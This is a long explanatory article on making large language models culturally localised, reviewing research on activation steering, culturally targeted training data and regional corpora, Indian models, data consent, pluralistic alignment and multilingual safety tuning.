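Steering begins with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) used prompts with and without a statement such as "I live in Turkey". The steering vector is the average difference between the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer:

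v = (1/n) Σ [h(prompt with the country) − h(prompt without it)],

where n is the number of pairs and h is the state at the chosen layer. Suppose that a state had only three numbers. If it were (2, 5, 1) with the country and (2, 3, 2) without it, the difference would be (0, 2, −1). Averaging over many pairs removes much of what is peculiar to a single question.

When the model later answers a new question, software replaces its state h with

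h′ = h + γv,

where γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, the example would add (0, 4, −2) to the state at that layer. The user's prompt stays the same, but the model continues as if it contained more information about Turkey. If γ is too small the answer hardly changes, and if it is too large the text may stop making sense.

Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues found that a vector from one task also worked on others. They then averaged the vectors for several cultures and applied this "universal" vector to a language they had left out of the average. It still made the answers more local. The vector contained nothing specific to the new culture, so the model must have drawn on its own knowledge and on clues in the prompt.

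### What steering has achieved

Han and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 12B after multilingual instruction tuning. They made a "local" vector from 100 BLEnD questions with and without the place name, and an "English" vector from academic questions in English and other languages. The table shows average accuracy when they applied either vector in a middle layer.

| Version | Academic questions | Local questions |
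|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 59.74% | 46.90% |
| With the English vector | 59.90% | 46.45% |
| With the local vector | 59.60% | 48.12% |

The local vector improved the score on local questions but slightly lowered the academic score. In deeper layers, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular, so adding one barely affected movement along the other. Han and colleagues therefore applied the local vector in a deeper layer than the English one, and both scores improved. The combination also reduced the models' preference for answers linked to Britain or the United States by up to 4 percentage points. The gains were all small. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in the BLEnD competition, instead used vectors for languages, on the theory that a model's representations of language and culture overlap.

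Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built more detailed vectors. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's state into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. One feature responded to olives and olive oil and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. They ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through the models and selected the features that best indicated which country a statement was about. For each country, they averaged these features, subtracted the average for the other countries, and converted the result into a steering vector.

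They then asked for pieces of creative writing. Two language models judged which of two texts better reflected the target country, and any disagreement between them counted as a tie. With Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country won 48 percent of comparisons against a prompt saying "I am from" that country, and lost 24 percent. It won 53 percent and lost 17 percent on how rare the cultural details were. Combining steering with the prompt won 55 percent of comparisons on cultural fit against the prompt alone.

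The results varied by country. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons on cultural fit and lost three. Steering towards Egypt won five and lost 11, but when the country's name was added, it won 13 and lost five. Khanuja and colleagues could not explain why. They take the successes as evidence that the models often have cultural knowledge they do not use by default. This fits the finding that models store many facts they fail to recall.

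The comparison favours steering, partly because Khanuja and colleagues chose its strength for each country by requiring the steered texts to score higher than the prompted ones for cultural fit. The two language models used as judges may also reward texts that cram in dishes and landmarks, and the researchers warn that strong steering could produce caricatures. Local readers would be better able to notice these.

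Steering also needs its own controls. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which studied personality traits rather than culture, found that real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large as those of random vectors of the same size and vectors from pairs with shuffled labels. A cultural study should make the same comparison and also test a vector for the wrong country.

Vectors can also target values. Dang and colleagues gave a model the same dilemma with two opposing choices and used the difference between its internal states as the vector. Their examples named no country, so a developer must still decide how far to move the model for a given population.

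### One request and the limits of all three methods

Suppose someone in Casablanca asks an assistant in Arabic what to bring to a colleague's wedding, and it recommends checking the couple's gift registry. The language suggests an Arabic-speaking country but not which one, and the model's Arabic training text may well contain more about Egypt than about Morocco.

A developer who knows that a user lives in Morocco could add this to the prompt. If the model learned about Moroccan weddings in training, it may then give more relevant wedding advice. But it may also describe a typical wedding from a travel guide, because the country alone doesn't indicate the couple's region, religion or budget.

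With retrieval, the system would search for wedding gifts in Morocco and pass the top results to the model. It might find the Casablanca blog post from earlier, even if a language identifier had kept it out of the training corpus. If the query left out Morocco, the results might describe weddings in Cairo. If travel sites ranked highest, the answer would repeat what outsiders say about Moroccans.

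To steer the model, the developer would need a vector for Morocco. Khanuja and colleagues did not make one, because they included only countries with at least 500 statements in their source. That rule also left out all of sub-Saharan Africa and South America. The developer could make one by comparing prompts with and without "I live in Morocco". The vector might make the model more likely to mention a Moroccan custom, but it would not contain a description of it.

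Suppose guests in the couple's neighbourhood always bring a particular sweet. Whether each method can help depends on where someone has written this custom down.

| Where the custom is described | Prompting or steering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| In the training text, and the model has learned it | May bring it out | May find it if the text is still available |
| Only on a web page outside the training text | Cannot supply it | May find it |
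| Nowhere in writing | Cannot supply it | Cannot find it |

Prompting and steering are most useful for cases in the first row, which may include many widely documented customs. The other two rows probably matter more for smaller communities. If nobody has written about the sweet, the assistant's most helpful answer would be to suggest asking the couple's relatives.

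## Changing the training data and the people who make it

A model can learn an unwritten custom only if someone records it and a developer trains on the record. Researchers have done far more recording than training. Chakraborty and colleagues found more than 100 papers that contributed a dataset on cultural knowledge, but fewer than 20 that improved a system's cultural knowledge. They found a similar imbalance for cultural safety (over 60 dataset papers) and for behaviour that fits a culture's values (over 50), each with fewer than 20 papers on improvements.

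Many of the datasets are tests, so they can show that a model knows little about Moroccan weddings, for example, but they don't improve the model. Chakraborty and colleagues want researchers to focus on improving systems for a while. They also note that few teams reuse the programs others have built to generate cultural data.

Researchers who try to improve a model through training mostly use supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers. The main question is where the examples come from.

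### Surveys, online posts and native speakers

CultureLLM, a method from 2024, starts with 50 questions from the World Values Survey. A language model rewords them many times, and the method pairs each version with the typical answer from the target culture. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on this data did about 8 percent better on average on a large set of culture-related tests, many of them about detecting offensive language. The method is cheap because it reuses existing survey answers, but rewording the questions adds no new facts about the culture.

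*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that models trained only on survey answers tended to treat different cultures as more alike, and that this training interfered with their factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia passages and NormAd's etiquette scenarios made the cultures more distinct again, although the effect on other tasks varied. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that training on survey answers reduced the variation between countries.

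CultureBank draws on TikTok and Reddit posts in which people describe customs they have encountered at home or abroad. Software condenses the posts into about 23,000 short descriptions, and fine-tuning on these improved models' performance on other cultural tasks. The posts include everyday habits that surveys don't cover. However, many describe what some group does, and Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman warn that statements of this kind can yield stereotypes.

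For CARE, native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated about 31,700 answers to 3,490 questions about their cultures. Preference training on these ratings improved several models more than training on larger, general-purpose preference data did. Models that already did well on cultural questions gained the most, probably because preference training can make a model favor good answers only if the model can already produce them.

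The three projects used different models and tests, so their gains can't be ranked. Their methods also suit different problems. Survey data can shift the opinions a model expresses, posts can supply knowledge of customs it lacks, and native speakers' ratings can correct answers that are accurate but sound wrong to a local reader.

### Choosing examples by their wording

Fine-tuning takes time and money, so it would be useful to recognise good cultural training data in advance. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* tested whether simple measurements of the text could identify such data. It covered 32 datasets in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, including news articles, exam questions and social media posts. The researchers measured how varied each dataset's vocabulary was, how repetitive it was, and how similar its examples were in meaning. They then used principal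 component analysis to combine related measurements into three scales, which captured between 84 and 96 percent of the variation between datasets in each language.

To select examples within a dataset, they gave each one the score

a = Σ x_q v_q,

where x_q is the example's value on feature q and v_q is that feature's weight on the chosen scale. They fine-tuned three small models (from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families) on the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples or a random selection of the same size. With five datasets and three models, each row of the table covers 15 comparisons. A selection counts as better if it beat the random one on more cultural benchmarks than it lost.

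| Language and main feature of the scale | Examples selected | Better than random | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, range of vocabulary | Highest | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Arabic, range of vocabulary | Lowest | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Japanese, similarity in meaning | Highest | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Japanese, similarity in meaning | Lowest | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Chinese, range of vocabulary | Highest | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Chinese, range of vocabulary | Lowest | 7 | 3 | 5 |

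The Arabic result is odd because opposite ends of the same scale both beat the random selection. Both ends seem to have been compared with the same random examples, so an unusually poor random sample could have made both look good. The Japanese result is more convincing, but it is the clearest result from nine scales, and one of them could easily stand out by chance.

The same examples could also help one model and harm another. One selection from COIG-PC, a Chinese collection, raised the Llama model's average result by 24 percent of the benchmarks' score range and lowered the Mistral model's by 11 percent. No rule for selecting data worked across languages and models, so a developer would have to test any selection on the model being trained.

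### Training a model to choose its thinking language

Reasoning models usually think in English or Chinese, whatever language the user writes in. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, trained five open models to choose a language for each question. The training had three steps:

1. The model answers 200 questions, translates its own reasoning into 30 languages and trains on the translations. It can then reason in any of these languages on request.
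2. It answers 4,413 questions based on CultureBank twice, reasoning once in English and once in a language linked to the culture. A second model judges which answer better reflects the custom that CultureBank records.
3. The original model trains on the better answer and its reasoning. The researchers discard ties.

They tested the models on English questions about food customs (FORK) and general cultural knowledge (CulturalBench). The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

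| Model | FORK, before | FORK, after | CulturalBench, before | CulturalBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 73.7 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 73.9 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.9 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 55.3 | 58.7 | 38.6 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 74.1 | 76.3 | 57.2 | 60.9 |

Ye and colleagues argue that the advantage of thinking in a culture's own language persists in larger models. Among questions where a model switched language, the net benefit was about the same at all three Qwen sizes. But the largest model's overall gain was only 0.73 points on each test, which is of little practical use.

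Some of the improvement probably also came from training on answers that matched CultureBank. The two DeepSeek models improved even more on CulturalBench when they answered without reasoning, and so had no thinking language to choose. Their scores rose from 29.6 to 44.8 percent and from 35.0 to 51.1 percent.

Ye and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to check the cultural facts that models recalled while reasoning. After training, the two smaller Qwen models recalled fewer facts, but the share that was correct rose by about 6 points. Ye and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 points for the largest model, but the two scores they give for it differ by 10.9.

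The models also kept their weaknesses because they learned from their own output. When asked mathematics questions in Swahili, the smallest Qwen model gave its final answer in Swahili 26 percent of the time before training and 24 percent afterwards.

### Who contributes and on what terms

The only people from the cultures concerned who contributed to x1's training data were those whose posts went into CultureBank. Aya and PRISM, the two post-training datasets with a high cultural share, involved people more directly. For Aya, Cohere's research lab recruited about 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries, who wrote and corrected requests and answers in 65 languages. They were unpaid, and several became co-authors of the paper that presented the dataset. PRISM recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and paid them. Each person chatted with several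 models and rated the answers. The dataset links each person's ratings to a pseudonymous profile, so developers can see what kind of person preferred which answer.

Each arrangement leaves some people out. Volunteers need free time and a reason to care about the project, and a paid platform reaches only people in countries where it operates. A pseudonym protects a contributor who gives an unpopular opinion but rules out public credit.

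Recruiting a varied group of raters isn't enough if they all have to choose between similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that few sets of model answers include any that express traditional values. A rater with traditional views can only pick the least unsuitable answer from the other sets, so the model can't learn what that rater would have preferred. The project therefore prompted models to produce deliberately different answers for people to compare. The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, has almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Using more varied answers also made training methods better at learning preferences that vary between people.

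### Corpora for one language or country

Other groups start with pretraining by building corpora for languages that the large web collections represent poorly. This doesn't always require a large organisation. For *PashtoCorp*, the independent researcher Rahman (2026) collected 1.25 billion words of Pashto, a language with 60 million speakers, from 39 sources. The software can assemble the corpus on one machine in less than a day. Rahman then trained an existing multilingual model on part of the corpus, and its perplexity on unseen Pashto text fell from 8.1 to 6.1.

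Books and encyclopedias may contribute much more than their small share of the corpus, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Digitised books and reports make up 0.6 percent of the documents, yet 35 percent of the corpus's distinct words appear only in them. Some of these may be scanning errors counted as words. When Rahman left out Wikipedia, which makes up 0.7 percent of the documents, the model's F1 score for finding names in text fell from about 20 to 10 percent. But the test sentences come from Wikipedia, and the result is from a single run with only 100 training sentences. In two of Rahman's experiments with that many sentences, the corpus helped in one and harmed in the other.

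PashtoCorp also has some of the problems of web text. Rahman keeps a document if at least 70 percent of its words are written in the range of characters that Pashto uses, but Arabic, Farsi and Urdu use most of the same characters, so the filter can't remove an Urdu page that an earlier corpus mislabelled as Pashto. A third of the documents come from Azadi Radio and Voice of America, two broadcasters funded by the US government. Rahman acknowledges that the corpus has too little Pashto from Pakistan and the diaspora. The corpus also lacks social media, and training a model on PashtoCorp did not help it detect offensive posts.

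A national corpus can represent languages as unequally as a global one. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) combines public text collections in South Africa's eleven official written languages. About 84 percent of the tokens are in Afrikaans or English. isiZulu, the first language of 24 percent of South Africans, has 8 percent of the tokens, and isiNdebele, with a million speakers, has 0.02 percent.

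Lombard and colleagues tried limiting Afrikaans and English to 25 percent of the text each, but the resulting model did worse on later tasks, so they kept the natural proportions. The loss of text, rather than the more even balance, could explain the worse results. If the other nine languages have to supply half of the text without repetition, the corpus shrinks from 3.8 billion tokens to about 1.2 billion. The finished model, MzansiLM, has only 125 million weights. When trained further on the single task of turning structured data into isiXhosa sentences, it outscored a model more than four times its size. Its tests covered language skills such as labelling names and classifying news, but not culture.

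European Portuguese has a different problem, because most Portuguese text online is Brazilian. For *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) started from Portugal's national web archive instead of Common Crawl. They removed pages whose addresses indicated they were Brazilian and ended up with 41 billion tokens from 1997 to 2024. According to the average of two classifiers, about 15 percent of the corpus is still Brazilian. News and blogs account for 85 percent of the tokens, so the corpus is a better record of what Portuguese people publish than of how they talk.

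### Testing the promise of Indian models

A regional corpus is culturally useful only if models trained on it know more about the region or respond more suitably to its people. India is a good place to check this because several groups there have released their own models. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar et al., 2025) describes a model built from scratch and argues that fine-tuning comes too late to make a model represent India fairly. Param-1 was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, more than a third of them Hindi and the rest English.

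The table compares it with other small pretrained models. SANSKRITI contains 21,853 questions in English about Indian festivals, food, arts and history, and MILU takes its questions from Indian exams.

| Model | SANSKRITI | MILU in Hindi | MILU in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (Google) | 69.8% | 29.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (Alibaba) | 69.7% | 33.6% | 49.8% |
| Granite 3.1 2B (IBM) | 61.0% | 26.1% | 36.1% |
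| Param-1 2.9B | 60.2% | 30.2% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 55.5% | 29.4% | 37.6% |
| Sarvam-1 2B (India) | 52.6% | 28.5% | 32.1% |

Param-1 came fourth on SANSKRITI, a test of Indian culture, almost 10 points behind an American and a Chinese model. The test is only in English, which may favour models with more English training, so Param-1 could do better on the same questions in Hindi. The paper's text describes Param-1's results on India-specific tasks as state of the art and gives its score on MILU in Hindi as 48.3 percent, but the paper's own table lists 30.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged Param-1's Hindi writing to be better than that of three rival models.

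Much of its data also came less directly from India than the language labels suggest. Nearly a third of the text in the second and third phases of pretraining was matched English and Hindi sentences, many of them presumably translations. For post-training, DeepSeek-V3 turned Indian books, speeches and websites into requests and answers. A Qwen model, also Chinese, then rated all the examples for fluency and relevance to Indian or general needs, and Pundalik and colleagues kept only those with perfect scores. Foreign language models therefore strongly influenced what counted as a good Indian answer.

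Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested the promise more broadly by comparing six Indian models with six global ones. To measure opinions, they used 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans clearly disagree, and calculated

tilt = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)],

where Sim is the similarity between two sets of answers, from 0 to 1. Suppose that a model's similarity is 0.5 to Indians and 0.6 to Americans, whose similarity to each other is also 0.6. The tilt is then −0.1 / 0.4 = −0.25, or a quarter of the way from neutral to fully American. Sarvam-M, an Indian model with 24 billion weights, scored about −0.22, which was further towards the United States than the French model it was built on. None of the models tilted significantly towards India when asked in English. With Hindi prompts, two Indian models did so, but only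 slightly.

Four of the Indian models are fine-tuned versions of global ones, so Agarwal and colleagues could check what the extra training added. The table shows accuracy on CulturalBench.

| Global model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra 7B | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata 7B | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta 8B | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
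| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M 24B | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only one of the four models improved on India. The paper marks all four changes on Indian questions as statistically significant, but this overstates the evidence, because there were just 46 such questions, which each model answered 120 times with the options in different orders. Sarvam-M's loss of 2 points amounts to less than one question. The higher scores on American culture could also mean that the 20 American questions were easier. The table does show that training on Indian languages brought no large gain in knowledge of India.

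The biggest drop was in etiquette. When told only that a scenario took place in India, Sarvam-M judged 35 percent of 29 cases correctly, barely better than guessing, compared with 61 percent for Mistral. For example, it accepted a guest passing the salt with only the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Agarwal and colleagues counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so some of the drop may have occurred because Sarvam-M followed instructions less well.

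They also repeated the earlier writing experiment with 115 Indians, some of whom received suggestions from Sarvam-M and some from GPT-4o. Texts written with Sarvam-M were slightly more similar to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o (0.575 compared with 0.559). Sarvam-M suggested Diwali as a favourite festival, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still produced phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

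Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Several of the Indian models learned to follow instructions from English examples machine-translated into Hindi, and this small amount of text could hardly outweigh the mostly Western text from pretraining. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by training a model on original Indian text. Pretraining a model in India is not enough to solve the problem, since Krutrim-2, which an Indian company appears to have trained from scratch, also leaned towards American opinions.

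### Consent, control and documentation

Most people who write original text never agreed to have it used to train a model. Crawlers usually follow robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner says what software may copy. Vinagre and colleagues respected these files and used only pages at least a year old, because the Portuguese archive waits that long to avoid drawing readers away from publishers. They also removed email addresses, phone numbers and public IP addresses. These protections are sensible, but robots.txt records only the wishes of the site's owner. The Casablanca blogger probably can't edit the file if a large platform hosts the blog.

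A model might also repeat someone's text word for word. Vinagre and colleagues gave AMALIA, a Portuguese model trained on an early version of the corpus, the first half of 1,000 documents. In 99 percent of cases, it reproduced at most six words of the original before diverging, about the same as the model it was built on. This is reassuring about copying but has no bearing on whether the writers would have agreed to their text being used.

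Some communities want to decide for themselves how their language data is used. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, recorded its community's speech to build language tools and refused to hand the data to outside companies. It created the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, under which it looks after the data for the people it came from without claiming to own it. Outsiders need permission to use the data, and the benefits should return to Māori. Unlike robots.txt, the licence gives the community a say in how its data is used, although it can't recover text that crawlers have already copied. Refusing access may also leave general-purpose models with less knowledge of Māori life, a drawback the community can weigh for itself.

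Agarwal and colleagues propose something similar for cultural examples and norms. Local universities and civil society groups would keep small, regularly updated collections. Communities would decide what to record and who could use it, and could also audit models for misrepresentation. The aim is to give communities power, not to provide AI companies with free labour. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works for training a large model, and it would need funding.

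Control is also a matter of safety for groups at risk. Rahman warns against using PashtoCorp to identify or monitor Pashto speakers, many of whom live in conflict zones. But a warning in a paper is much weaker than a licence that forbids such use, and the corpus is freely available.

Good documentation makes these choices visible. Since 2018, researchers have recommended that every dataset come with a description of who made it, whose language it contains, how contributors were paid, and what it should not be used for. Details such as Rahman's list of missing dialects and Vinagre and colleagues' estimate of Brazilian text help a developer decide whether a corpus fits a purpose. Nwatu and colleagues found that many datasets lack even a clear statement of which country they represent.

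### Practices with some evidence behind them

Developers should clean pages before judging their quality. Vinagre and colleagues removed very short and repeated lines, such as menus, before applying the usual filters. In a test on one collection, 19 percent more documents passed the same filters as a result. For a small language, recovering text this way may be easier than finding new sources.

Original writing by local people should take priority over translated examples. Sahu and colleagues got almost no cultural gain from translated English prompts, and the Indian models that relied on such prompts did no better. This evidence is indirect, because no study here compared equal amounts of original and translated text in the same model.

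A developer who fine-tunes a model for a region should compare the result with the original model. Without that comparison, Sarvam-M's 79 percent on Indian questions would look like a success. Developers should likewise compare any method of selecting data with several random selections, since a single one can be unrepresentative.

Contributors should come from different parts of a country as well as different countries. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues asked people in northern, southern, eastern, western and central India the same 515 questions about everyday life, and recorded each region's answers separately. A dataset built this way lets a model learn that a custom belongs to one region, whereas a single national answer would attribute it to all of India or leave it out.

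Finally, tests should guide what developers collect next. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for gathering cultural data in many languages, designed both to reveal gaps and to help close them. If a model fails on questions about Moroccan weddings in both Arabic and English, the next step is to pay people in Morocco to describe some. The developer should then hold back some of these descriptions from training and use them to test whether the rest helped.

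## How far a model should adapt to local norms

Better data can teach a model what people in a place expect, but developers still have to decide when the model should act on those expectations. Suppose a visitor to India asks which hand to use for passing food at a family dinner. The model should warn against using the left hand alone, because the visitor wants to fit in, and following the custom takes almost no effort and leaves nobody at the table worse off.

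Suppose a 19-year-old woman has a place at a university in another city. Her parents want her to turn it down and stay at home, and in her community daughters usually defer to their parents on such matters. She asks a language model what to do. She could miss out on an education if the model's answer follows the local norm, or lose the support of a family she loves and depends on if it ignores the norm, and the model doesn't know which loss would be worse for her.

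### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a system pluralistic if it can represent diverse human values and perspectives. It defines three ways for a model to do so.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window is

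W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x},

and the model's response should cover everything in it. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may also exclude some answers, for instance on safety grounds.

A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective on request, such as that of a culture, a philosophical school or a single value. Its answer has to be consistent with that perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population G would:

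P(y | x, model) = P(y | x, G).

Suppose that, of 100 adults in the young woman's community, 70 would tell her to obey her parents, 25 would suggest a compromise such as studying closer to home, and 5 would tell her to enrol anyway.

| Kind of pluralism | What she receives |
|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that explains all three options and the reasons for each |
| Steerable, if she asks for a traditional elder's view | The case for obeying her parents |
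| Steerable, if she asks for a women's rights campaigner's view | The case for enrolling |
| Distributional | One piece of advice, which is to obey in 70 out of 100 conversations |

The distributional model would give her poor advice, because she would in effect receive the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this kind of pluralism for simulating populations and testing surveys, where the aim is to capture the spread of answers. Someone must also choose which population the model represents, and women her age might split very differently from all adults.

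Steering leaves more of the choice to the user, but only if she knows which perspectives to ask for. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies cultural alignment as a form of steering. In practice, the requested perspective is often just a country, which gives the model little information about where she stands within it.

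The Overton answer suits her best, although its content depends on which opinions the developer counts as reasonable. If an opinion needs 10 percent support, the answer omits the option of enrolling anyway. If the answer gives every opinion equal weight, it may create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although this is difficult for models. Those numbers would help the young woman predict how people will react to her decision, but not determine which option is right.

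Users also tend to prefer assertive answers, so ordinary preference training may make a model less likely to present several views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, gathered views from models specialised in different communities and used another model to summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes training one small model to present the range of views by itself.

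### The case for adapting

The argument for adaptation starts from respect. Adults are entitled to live by norms that a model's developers would not choose, and an assistant that corrects them uninvited treats those norms as mistakes. Sorensen and colleagues add that many modern societies see accepting competing values as a value in itself. Respect is a stronger reason to adapt to an individual's choices than to the norms of their culture. The young woman is entitled to defer to her parents, but that doesn't mean her assistant should urge her to.

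Adaptation also makes advice more useful. Telling someone to take out a student loan and move into a dormitory is little help if neither is available. Models often fail to apply what they know about a user's culture. In *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) want developers to treat this ability as being as basic as factual accuracy. Usefulness is a good reason to consider local conditions, but a model can do that without recommending whatever most local people would.

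The best-supported premise is that no default is neutral. A model that never adapted would still express norms from its training data and from the people who rated its answers. GPT-4o's ordinary survey answers resembled those of Finns, so without adaptation it would advise the young woman from something like a Finnish point of view. Plum and colleagues argue that all language carries a perspective, and that some "bias" is desirable if it lets a model interpret a situation as a local person would.

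So developers have to justify the existing default as well as any change to it. But the local majority's view is one possible replacement, and an Overton answer is another. The three premises therefore make a strong case for adapting tone, examples and practical details. On a decision as serious as the young woman's, they give more support to explaining what her community expects than to endorsing it.

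### Objections and replies

A local norm is usually the majority's norm, and a model that adapts to it can leave out everyone else. In the invented community, 30 of the 100 adults would not simply tell the young woman to obey, but a model that always gave the majority's answer would never mention their views.

Developers who train on ratings from a panel of people can reduce this problem by changing how they combine the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas from welfare economics. If j_i is person i's rating of an answer and n is the number of people, the answer's overall score is

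w = ((1/n) Σ j_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0, the score is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, it is the geometric mean. As α rises, low ratings count for more, until only the lowest one matters. Suppose eight out of ten people rate "obey your parents" 9 and two rate it 1, while eight rate a compromise 7 and two rate it 6.

| Advice | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
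| Obey your parents | 7.4 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Seek a compromise | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6 |

The majority's favourite wins only when ratings are combined by the ordinary average. A very high α lets one hostile rater veto any answer, and people may use the rating scale differently. Someone also has to choose the panel, and if it includes no young women, changing α won't bring in their views.

Governments may also present their own interests as culture. Plum and colleagues describe culture as partly shaped by disputes and power relations, so an official account is likely to favour one side. Ziems and colleagues note that governments and non-profit organisations may write the dominant perspectives into laws and policies. Developers can learn norms from a wide range of residents instead of officials. This works less well where people can't speak freely, because their survey answers and online writing may repeat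 the official view.

A harder objection is that some norms harm the people who live under them. Some World Values Survey respondents saw wife-beating as justifiable, and a distributionally pluralistic model would sometimes agree with them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would repeat common but harmful opinions, and suggest restricting it to reasonable answers.

The usual reply is to set a minimum standard of rights that no local norm can override. The objection that any such standard also comes from a particular culture is weaker when people inside the local culture reject the norm too. The young woman belongs to her community, and her doubts are part of its disagreement about what daughters owe their parents. Even a harmful norm is worth describing to her, since she needs to know how her family might react.

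A model that guesses a user's culture from language may stereotype the user. Two sisters from the same town may want different lives. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives can hide differences among the people they are meant to represent. More detailed labels would help, but a user's own account of her situation is better evidence than any label.

### Training on global and local harms

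*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a model to avoid both universal and culturally specific harms. The researchers paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 prompts that might draw out harmful answers. The writers labelled the harm in each prompt as global if people anywhere would recognise it, or local if understanding it takes cultural or historical knowledge. About a third of the prompts were labelled local, from 19 percent in Arabic to 49 percent in Filipino.

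A request for help with suicide is an example of a global harm. One example of a local harm is a prompt in Filipino that asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't be educated. The education system has long left the Badjao out, which an outsider may not know. A model that understands this context should resist the local prejudice, so adapting to a place doesn't always mean agreeing with its majority.

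To create training data, the researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had Command R+, a Cohere model, write variations. Two models answered each one, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. These examples made up 15 percent of the training data, and the rest were general requests. The researchers then trained Aya 23 8B, a small multilingual model, in six of the languages, first on the preferred answers and then on the pairs of answers.

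On a set of translated prompts, harmful answers fell by 54.7 percent. The model also became more helpful on ordinary requests, where its answers beat the original model's in 71 percent of comparisons. The next table shows the share of its answers to the native speakers' prompts that GPT-4 judged harmful, depending on which safety examples the researchers used. The first row is calculated from the reductions they report.

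| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers, local prompts | Harmful answers, global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | About 26% | About 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local examples alone worked best, even against global harms. This is some evidence against the fear that local training weakens general safety, but the result may depend on the method. When the researchers trained only on the preferred answers instead of pairs, the three versions differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The benefits were also uneven. In French, harmful answers fell by 32 percent overall, but local harms increased.

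GPT-4 probably missed many harmful answers. It judged 14.4 percent of the finished model's answers harmful, while human raters judged 30.5 percent harmful. GPT-4 and the raters agreed 79.7 percent of the time, which Aakanksha and colleagues consider high, but a judge that called every answer harmless would have agreed with the raters 69.5 percent of the time. The human ratings still confirm a large improvement, since raters judged 56.7 percent of the original model's answers harmful.

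Cohere used multilingual safety tuning and preference training for its Aya Expanse models, released later in 2024. But such training doesn't resolve the young woman's case. She isn't trying to get a harmful answer, and a model could advise her either to obey or to enrol without a rater flagging its answer.

### What developers' and governments' rules allow

Developers now publish rules for such cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows localisation in the company's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, to override only guidelines, the lowest level of rules, unless the law requires more. The April 2025 version defines guidelines as instructions that context can override without an explicit request. For example, asking a model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A local convention about politeness could presumably override a guideline on style in the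 same way.

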